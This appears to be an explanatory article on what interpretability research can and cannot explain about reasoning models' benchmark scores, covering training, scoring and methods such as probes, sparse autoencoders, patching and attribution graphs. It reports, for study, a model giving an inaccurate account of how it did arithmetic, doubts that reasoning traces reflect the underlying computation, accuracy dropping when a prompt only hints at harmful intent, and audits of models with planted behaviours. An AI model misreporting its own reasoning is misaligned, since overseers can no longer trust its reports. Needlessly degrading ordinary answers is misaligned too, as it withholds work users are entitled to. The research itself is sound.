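# How reasoning models reach high benchmark scores: what interpretability research has and has not explained

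## What is a reasoning model, and what would count as explaining its score?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long intermediate text, called the chain of thought or reasoning trace, before its final answer. The idea began in 2022 as a prompting technique. Language models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and arithmetic when the prompt contained worked examples, or just a request to go step by step. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first model trained to write a chain of thought, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

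Reasoning models now score near the ceiling on tests that for years seemed too hard for AI. Researchers mostly don't know how the models do this internally. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), still describes them as largely "black boxes". To identify what remains unexplained, we need a rough understanding of the models, their training and how the tests work.

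### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of one. It turns each token into a list of numbers, usually thousands long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Most methods for looking inside a model read or change activations.

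Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. An attention head moves information between positions by computing a weight for every token so far and adding a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current activation. In a long calculation, for example, a head can copy a digit from forty tokens back. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the activation by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Heads and blocks add their output to the activation rather than overwriting it, so later layers can still use earlier results.

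After the last layer, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because of this random draw, called next-token sampling, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on another.

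The stack has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps can go into any single token. Written reasoning loosens this limit because the model makes another pass through the stack for each token it writes, and that token then becomes input to later passes. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes the text as a kind of external memory.

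### Three stages of training

Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers in its matrices, until it assigns high probability to the actual next token across a very large body of text. One well-documented base model is DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the base model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The text came from web pages and e-books and included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as answers by OpenAI's models that people had posted online. The base model had therefore been trained on many examples of worked reasoning before DeepSeek trained it to reason.

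Distillation is supervised training on reasoning traces that a stronger model generated. The student model learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on much less text, more carefully selected, and so learns to continue a trace as its teacher would. DeepSeek produced several small models this way. This stage is optional. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental counterpart to R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

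Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own answers, without example traces. The model samples several answers to a problem, an automatic checker marks them, and training makes the tokens that led to correct answers more likely. In mathematics the checker compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. R1-Zero's training also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags, but the reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound.

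The rule that turns marks into updates is, in DeepSeek's case and many others, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each answer with the others in its group:

$A_i = (R_i - \text{mean}(R)) / \text{std}(R)$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, usually 1 or 0, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which sets how strongly the update pushes that answer's probability up or down. Suppose the model samples 8 answers and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero, and because correct answers are rarer here, the update pushes each one up three times as hard as it pushes each wrong one down. GRPO also caps the size of a single change and penalises drift from a reference copy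 of the model.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the group has no effect. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation of the group's rewards sets the strength of the update, so an evenly split group has the most effect. Across 215,608 mathematics problems, they put the share of groups of eight that are all right or all wrong at 44%. For a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, the share is about 85%.

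Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If a trace contains a blunder, a correction and then the right result, the update makes all three more likely. This is one reason outsiders can infer so little about what R1-Zero learned from its training rule, even though they know the rule exactly. DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. That is about 5.3 million answers, each graded on little more than whether it was right. During training, the model's average accuracy on a hard mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

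### One attempt or many

Those two percentages are pass@1 scores: the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems. The more general pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem with success rate $p$ per sample, *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives it as

$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$

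With $p = 2\%$ and $k = 64$, this is $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or about 73%, so a model that rarely solves a problem in one attempt will probably solve it at least once in 64.

In practice $p$ is unknown, and plugging in the observed success rate gives too low a figure on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) pointed out. Researchers instead use that paper's correction. They draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. For 2 correct out of 8 and $k = 4$, the correction gives 79%, while the plug-in formula gives 68%. The estimate assumes that the samples are independent draws from the model on the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states this condition explicitly because people have applied the formula where it fails, for example by counting the separate tests of one program as separate attempts.

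pass@1 and pass@k can come apart badly. Imagine a model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, and a second model with an even chance on every problem. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At $k = 64$ the first model is still at 50%, while the second is practically at 100%. Much of the argument over whether training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more dependable turns on this difference. A high pass@k is also of limited use to someone with no checker, who has 64 answers and no means of telling which is right.

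### What the benchmarks ask

Five benchmarks recur in this research. GSM8K has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems in seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus. According to *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026), a MATH-500 answer is correct if it exactly matches the stored answer after software standardizes the notation. GSM8K is simpler to mark because each answer is a single number.

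The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students, with 15 problems in three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so an answer can be marked by comparing two numbers. The two papers set each year contain only 30 problems in total, so scores have wide error bars. In Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), an open-source version of the test, a small OpenAI model got 23 right (76.7%), with a standard error of almost 8 percentage points. GPQA asks graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. The most-used subset is GPQA Diamond.

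FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, is the hardest of the five benchmarks. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes 338 original problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The 43 most difficult form Tier 4. The model may run Python code while it works, and it must submit a short Python function that returns the answer. Each problem is worth one point, with no partial credit. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version to deal with errors in 42% of the problems.

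By late 2026 all five were largely solved. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists MATH-500, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond under "Legacy Evaluations", and GSM8K is easier than all three. On FrontierMath Tier 4, scores in April 2025 were indistinguishable from zero, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a September 2026 score of 97.6%.

The score on all five benchmarks depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer earns the same point whether the model guessed it, remembered the solution or derived it validly.

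### Four levels of explanation

Suppose a model gets an AIME counting problem right, and someone asks why. The simplest answer describes its pattern of scores: it solves 28 of 30 such problems, and it does better on algebra than on geometry. This is behavioural evaluation, which judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. It is easy to do and may be enough to predict the next result, but it adds little when scores are near the maximum. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 in January 2025, and the Indian model Sarvam-105B has a reported score of 98.6%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) treats that score only as proof of competence, because strong models now have similar scores at the top of that test. A high score also doesn't show which questions a model still gets wrong. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks.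 What's Next?* (2026) mentions a GSM8K question, something of a trick, that even GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong.

The written trace contains information that the marks lack. In the counting problem, it might show the model splitting the problem into cases, adding them up, writing "wait", noticing a double count and subtracting it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment with problems that the three best earlier models had all solved. The researchers gave an AI judge only correct solutions to these problems and had it compare models in pairs. They used the comparisons to predict each model's ability on harder problems, and the error was about a fifth of that of a baseline that used only the scores. Predictions based on simple properties, such as the length of the text, did not reliably beat that baseline.

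That is evidence that traces differ in informative ways, but it doesn't show whether the text records the computation behind the answer. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model, and that one can remove a lot of it.

An account in terms of internal features describes the activations that produce the text. A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to a recognisable property, or a unit with the same role in a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For the counting problem, researchers might find a direction that becomes active just before the model writes "wait", and show that strengthening it produces more rechecking. They would then understand one part of the process, but not how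 the model counted the cases or detected the error.

A full account of the computation would also cover which attention heads fetched which numbers, which feed-forward blocks combined them, and why the checking direction became active at that line and not ten lines earlier. In one sense this is already available, since DeepSeek published R1's parameters and anyone running the model could log every operation. But with 37 billion active parameters, a trace of 10,000 tokens takes roughly 370 trillion multiplications, so the log would be complete but too long to be useful as an explanation. A mechanistic explanation has to reduce it to parts and steps few enough to follow while still getting the behaviour right, and nobody has one for a reasoning model working on a problem of AIME difficulty. Pan and colleagues say the field lacks a unified mechanistic theory even of multi-step reasoning in general.

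### Tests for an explanation

A proposed explanation at any level should predict behaviour that was not used to build it. If a direction sets off rechecking in algebra, its activity should also predict where the model will recheck in a chemistry problem that no one has examined yet. Even if it reads well, an explanation fitted to a trace after the fact has not been tested this way.

An explanation should also correctly predict what happens when researchers intervene on the model. A direction that is active before the model writes "wait" may only track the length of the trace. To test this, researchers change the activation, or replace it with one from another run (activation patching), and check whether the output changes as predicted. They also need a control, such as a random direction of the same size, because any large enough disturbance will change what the model writes. An account based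 only on scores doesn't describe the model's internal parts, so intervening on them can't test it.

The size of the effect also matters. R1-Zero gained 62.3 points on AIME 2024 during training. If deleting a feature lowered the trained model's score from 77.9% to 73%, the feature would account for about 8% of the gain, a real but small share. Even that could be an overestimate, because deleting a feature that all of the model's writing depends on would also lower the score. A more convincing test is to add the feature to the base model and measure how many of the 62.3 points it gains.

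The last test is whether the explanation holds on other models, and even good predictors have failed it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* repeated its exercise on older releases and found that judges calibrated on late-2024 models underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Findings about mechanisms may also fail to hold on other models, because most come from models with public parameters, often small ones. Researchers on both sides of the argument told Quanta Magazine that failures found in small open models may not carry over to the newest commercial systems, whose inner workings remain trade secrets.

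## Which methods can look inside a reasoning model, and what can each prove?

Anyone who has a model's parameters can record its activations while it runs, but these numbers come without labels. Methods that only read the activations can show what they correlate with. Other methods can show that activations affect the output by changing them and checking what happens.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that its latest line of algebra is wrong. They collect a few thousand lines from its traces, label each one right or wrong, and save the activation $x$ at the end of each line. They then fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

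$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$

is close to 1 for wrong lines and close to 0 for right ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally, they test the probe on lines that it wasn't trained on.

If the probe gets 90% of those right, the activations contain information that correlates with errors, and a weighted sum is enough to extract it. The model may never use that information. The probe may also be detecting something else, since wrong lines could be longer or come from harder problems. Matching the two sets of lines for length and difficulty helps. A probe also needs labels, so it can find only what someone has thought to look for.

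### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. The usual motivation for it is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them. An SAE tries to undo this by giving each concept its own entry in a large dictionary. In the common TopK version, the encoding and decoding steps are

$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$

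The first matrix turns an activation of perhaps 4,000 numbers into 65,000 feature values. TopK keeps the largest $k$ of them, perhaps 64, and sets the rest to zero. The second matrix holds one direction per feature, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of 64 directions plus the constant $b$. Training adjusts the matrices and $b$ to reduce the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Researchers then find the passages where a feature is most active and label the feature by what they have in common.

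Even a good label only describes a correlation. A feature may tend to be active on text about double counting without the model using it to notice double counting.

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, and the leftover $x - \hat{x}$ can contain things that the model relies on. When researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, the model's predictions get worse. The features also depend on how the dictionary was trained. A different random starting point gives a partly different set, and a larger dictionary may split one algebra feature into several narrower ones. The claim that a model has a feature for X is therefore partly a claim about the dictionary. Even networks with random, untrained weights can yield features that people find easy to label, so sensible labels are weak evidence of learned computation.

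Practical tests of SAEs have been disappointing. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on downstream tasks. In one task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, classifiers built on SAE features did worse than linear probes on prompts unlike those in training. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team has made a similar move, from focusing mainly on decomposing models completely to giving more weight to safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months.

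### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it writes. The simplest recipe is a difference of means. To get more rechecking, they average the activations just before the model rechecks its work, average the activations at ordinary points in the trace, and subtract:

$v = \bar{x}_{\text{recheck}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$

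The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers can instead optimise $v$ directly, starting with an arbitrary vector and adjusting it by gradient descent until adding it makes the desired text more likely. They usually include a penalty for changing the model's other predictions.

If adding the direction makes the model recheck more often, and adding random directions doesn't, then adding that direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour in that setting. Suppose a model rechecks on 2% of lines without the steering vector and 9% with it. If random vectors of the same length also raise the rate to 7%, most of the increase is not specific to that direction.

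Sufficiency also doesn't show that the model uses this direction when nobody intervenes. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) optimised a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he added it. He also found pairs of vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated third task. If each direction stood for one concept, adding it more strongly should strengthen that concept, and adding two directions should produce both concepts.

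One objection is that optimisation can find odd directions that the model never uses, while a difference of means comes from real activations. Hewitt replies that averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and that optimised vectors steer better. He accepts that some directions may behave linearly. Researchers should therefore test a steering vector at each strength and in each combination they plan to use.

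Ablation tests whether a model needs a direction by removing it. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Negatively steering a single feature associated with refusal brought it back to 93%, which restores $(93 - 48.1)/(100 - 48.1)$, or about 87%, of the loss. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the drop, but slightly weaker evidence that the drop requires it, because negative steering can push a feature further than removing it would.

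### Activation patching, with a worked example

Activation patching compares two runs of the same model. In an invented example, the clean prompt is "Tom has 7 apples and buys 5 more", and the corrupted prompt changes the 5 to 2, so the correct totals are 12 and 9. Let $M$ be the model's score for the token "12" minus its score for "9", just before it answers. Suppose $M$ is $+4$ in the clean run and $-2$ in the corrupted run.

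Now the researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the output of one attention head with its value from the clean run. $M$ rises to $+2.5$. The fraction of the effect restored is

$\dfrac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}} = \dfrac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \dfrac{4.5}{6} = 75\%$

At a temperature of 1, the odds shift from about 7 to 1 in favour of "9" to about 12 to 1 in favour of "12". As a control, the researcher inserts random numbers of the same overall size, and $M$ reaches only $-1.7$, or 5% restored. The effect therefore depends on what the head carried, not just on disturbing it.

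Next they do the reverse, putting the head's corrupted value into the clean run. $M$ falls only from $4$ to $3.4$, a tenth of the gap. The head is enough to restore most of the answer, but the model barely depends on it, presumably because other heads carry the same number.

Causal mediation analysis, the statistical framework behind patching, has names for these quantities. The total effect of changing the prompt is 6 points. The indirect effect, which passes through the head, is 4.5. The direct effect is the change in $M$ when the prompt changes but the head is held at its corrupted value. $M$ then rises from $-2$ to $3.4$, so the direct effect is 5.4. The indirect and direct effects add up to 9.9, much more than the total effect, because the two routes duplicate each other. For the same reason, one can't patch every head in turn and read the percentages as shares of a whole.

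The choice of corrupted prompt also determines what patching can find. Here both runs add two numbers, so patching can locate the parts that carry the 5 but could easily miss those that do the addition.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, applied the method to written reasoning in a model with half a billion parameters. It wasn't a reasoning model, so they used a worked example to prompt it to reason step by step. Their clean run used that prompt, and their corrupted run used one that led the model to answer immediately. They took attention-head outputs from each token of the clean run's reasoning and inserted them into the corrupted run at the point where it was about to answer. Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but patching a set of heads together shifted the model towards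 its step-by-step behaviour. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not produce the shift.

They also set those heads' outputs to zero, which damaged the answers. This is evidence that the heads are necessary, but they may never normally output zero, so some of the damage could come from giving later layers unusual input. For that reason, many researchers substitute an average value instead.

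### Attribution graphs

Patching tests components one by one or in sets. An attribution graph is an attempt to draw the whole chain of steps from a prompt to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built theirs on a replacement model, a version of the original in which more readable parts stand in for the feed-forward blocks. These parts form a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it predicts what the feed-forward blocks will output instead of reproducing its own input:

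$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature values, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of that layer's block. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. A feature at layer 3 can contribute to the output of layer 3 and of every later layer, which simplifies the graphs.

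On its own, the replacement is a rough copy of the original model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement gave the same top next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a set that excluded the tokens easiest for the model to predict. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing error back at each layer and freeze the attention weights at their original values. The output then matches exactly, but partly because of correction terms that nobody can interpret.

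With attention frozen, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activation of $s$ times a connection weight. These contributions are the arrows of the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so an algorithm removes the least influential parts of the graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and people group related ones by hand.

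Ameisen and colleagues graphed how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from there to the answer. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which positions the attention heads attend to, which the method doesn't explain. A graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why it moved. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a July 2025 follow-up that adds explanations of attention to the graphs, and another on how transcoders can go wrong.

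A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested such hypotheses by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Some of their checks are weaker, because their procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer and direct effects before that layer therefore agree with the graph automatically. They treat changes in the original model's output as the most important evidence.

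"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. A graph confirmed by an intervention shows that a mechanism operates on that prompt. It doesn't show how common the mechanism is, and the prompts on which the method failed may well involve more complicated computations.

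### Comparing a base model with its reasoning version

Model diffing compares two related models, such as a base model and its reasoning version. Researchers run both models on the same text and record their activations. They can subtract one set of activations from the other and train an SAE on the differences, or they can train a crosscoder, a single dictionary in which each feature has a separate direction for each model. If a feature's direction for the base model has near-zero length, reasoning training appears to have added that feature.

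A feature that appears in only one model in a crosscoder may exist in both. The penalty that keeps the crosscoder sparse can shrink the feature's direction to zero in the model where it is weaker. Researchers therefore need to check how much of each model's activations the feature accounts for.

A real difference between a model before and after reasoning training doesn't by itself explain the higher score, because the training also changes the length, format and tone of the model's text, and any of these can show up as a new feature. Researchers can build a hybrid of the two models to test how much of the gain a difference accounts for.

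### Why a long trace is harder than a short answer

An attribution graph covers a single output token, and a reasoning trace can easily contain 10,000 tokens. Ameisen and colleagues found on the order of a hundred active features at each token position, so such a trace would have about a million before any pruning. Patching a long trace is also slow. In a very small model, Dura and colleagues needed about 30 seconds on one graphics processor for each token position, so 10,000 positions would take around 82 hours.

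Faster computers would reduce the time needed to compute graphs, but graphs would still not explain the random choices made in sampling. A graph can explain why "wait" had a 30% chance of coming next, but not why the software drew it. Once written, "wait" may lead the model to recheck a whole page, yet the graph for a later token includes it only as part of the prompt. Even ten thousand perfect graphs would therefore not show which earlier choices mattered to the final answer. To find that out, researchers also have to vary the text by deleting or resampling sentences and letting the model continue.

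### Are individual neurons readable after all?

Researchers developed SAEs and transcoders because they had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers between the two matrices of a feed-forward block. When it is active, it adds a fixed direction, scaled by its value, to the model's activation. Early work found that many neurons responded to apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

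During 2026 several groups argued that this pessimism was mistaken. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as SAE features did, and that about 100 neurons could be enough to control a simple grammatical behaviour. The argument became much better known in October through *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish the older view. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7% or so have two related functions.

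Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures come from neurons gradually extending what they respond to. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call them unrelated. But the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include, and he warns against treating it as precise.

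Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them.

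They read these contributions using the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens measures how small changes at one layer affect later layers, averaged over many positions in text. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt this average, and offers a version that filters them out. Interpreting neurons may not require a dictionary, but it still depends on a tool that introduces errors.

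*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, tested whether short descriptions of neurons could predict anything new. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time, though that is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

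That last figure comes from one model and covers only neurons in the specialist sub-networks that the model selects for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts are compatible with a 100-neuron circuit for one grammatical rule, because preserving all of a model's predictions is a much stricter requirement than controlling one behaviour.

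Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that under 0.01% of the strongest models' internals are understood.

If Cammarata is right, the main benefit would be that researchers could study the model's own neurons without training a dictionary, wondering whether another dictionary would have given different features, or adding correction terms for what it missed. Comparing a base model with its reasoning version would also be simpler, because training starts from the base model's neurons and each one has an obvious counterpart. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made such comparisons on models with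 deliberately planted behaviours, and the neurons helped an auditor find those behaviours. Steering models with neurons also worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Readable neurons would still not explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, or make a trace shorter. Each neuron activation might be easy to describe, but a 10,000-token trace from the largest Gemma 3 model would involve almost 2.9 billion of them, at 286,000 neurons per token.

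## What can a model compute before it writes anything down?

A model writes a 10,000-token trace in 10,000 passes through its layers, choosing one token at the end of each pass. Researchers can explain parts of a few single passes, mostly on short prompts that the model answers immediately. These cases give some idea of what, and how much, a model can compute before it writes a token.

### Recalling one fact to reach another

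A model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have memorised the answer from similar sentences. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

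Swapping the Texas features for California features changed the answer to Sacramento, and this is the best evidence that the middle step matters. The researchers took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. They also suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected a group that promotes capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed that general group, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin should not respond this way.

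The same method worked on a medical prompt about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances. In the graph, the path to this suggestion went through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name. When researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of bile-duct and gallbladder disorders, for which other features were active.

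A correct answer without such an intervention is much weaker evidence. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can answer without working out the year if it has often seen her name near "United States". They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. In work that Pan and colleagues review, removing direct shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three.

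Testing models on invented facts rules out memorised answers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

### Adding two numbers

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. The first path estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The second path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the answer can be correct even when the estimate is a few units off.

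When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph contained the same two paths as before, so this description was wrong. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and learned to add by a separate process. The model gave its description after its answer, so the case isn't evidence about steps that a model writes before answering.

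The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the publication year, 1995. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

The model does not always output a sum as soon as it has computed one. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make the output "9" more likely, but they also feed later features that use the 9 to reach 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, strengthen this second effect. Lindsey and colleagues describe the graph showing this as only suggestive of a general strategy.

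In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied simple arithmetic in four open models, mainly Llama3-8B. They used activation patching to find the parts of the model that mattered, then replaced the activations of all other parts with their averages. On problems the full model got right, the parts they kept preserved 96% of the correct answer's score, where 0% is the score with every part averaged out. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

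Most of those neurons follow simple rules, or heuristics. One neuron that is active for 226 − 68 responds whenever the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns in the inputs or the result. Each raises the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics of this kind. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table.

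Claude's two paths fit this description fairly well, since each supplies only a partial clue. Whether to call a reliable combination of clues an algorithm is partly a matter of definition, but it differs in practice from the school method, which works for numbers of any length. A neuron that detects results from 150 to 180 doesn't help with results in the millions. The tests on Llama3-8B used only numbers up to 1,000, each a single token.

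*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) compares GPT-NeoX-20B, which is good at simple sums, with GPT-2 XL, which is bad at them. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to show which tokens they already make likely. In GPT-NeoX-20B, attention heads in the middle layers bring the numbers to the last position, and feed-forward blocks build up the result. The correct answer begins to emerge around layers 35 to 40 of 44 for larger sums, and as early as layer 26 for smaller ones. GPT-2 XL does not divide these tasks between attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

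That contrast is only a correlation, because the two models also differ in size and training, and both are several years old. Intervening on GPT-NeoX-20B gave firmer evidence that attention carries the inputs. Removing information about the plus sign from the attention output at layer 14 lowered the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%. The same model solved at most 12% of problems with three numbers, and in 62% of them the logit lens detected at most one of the three numbers at the last position.

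### Planning before the first word

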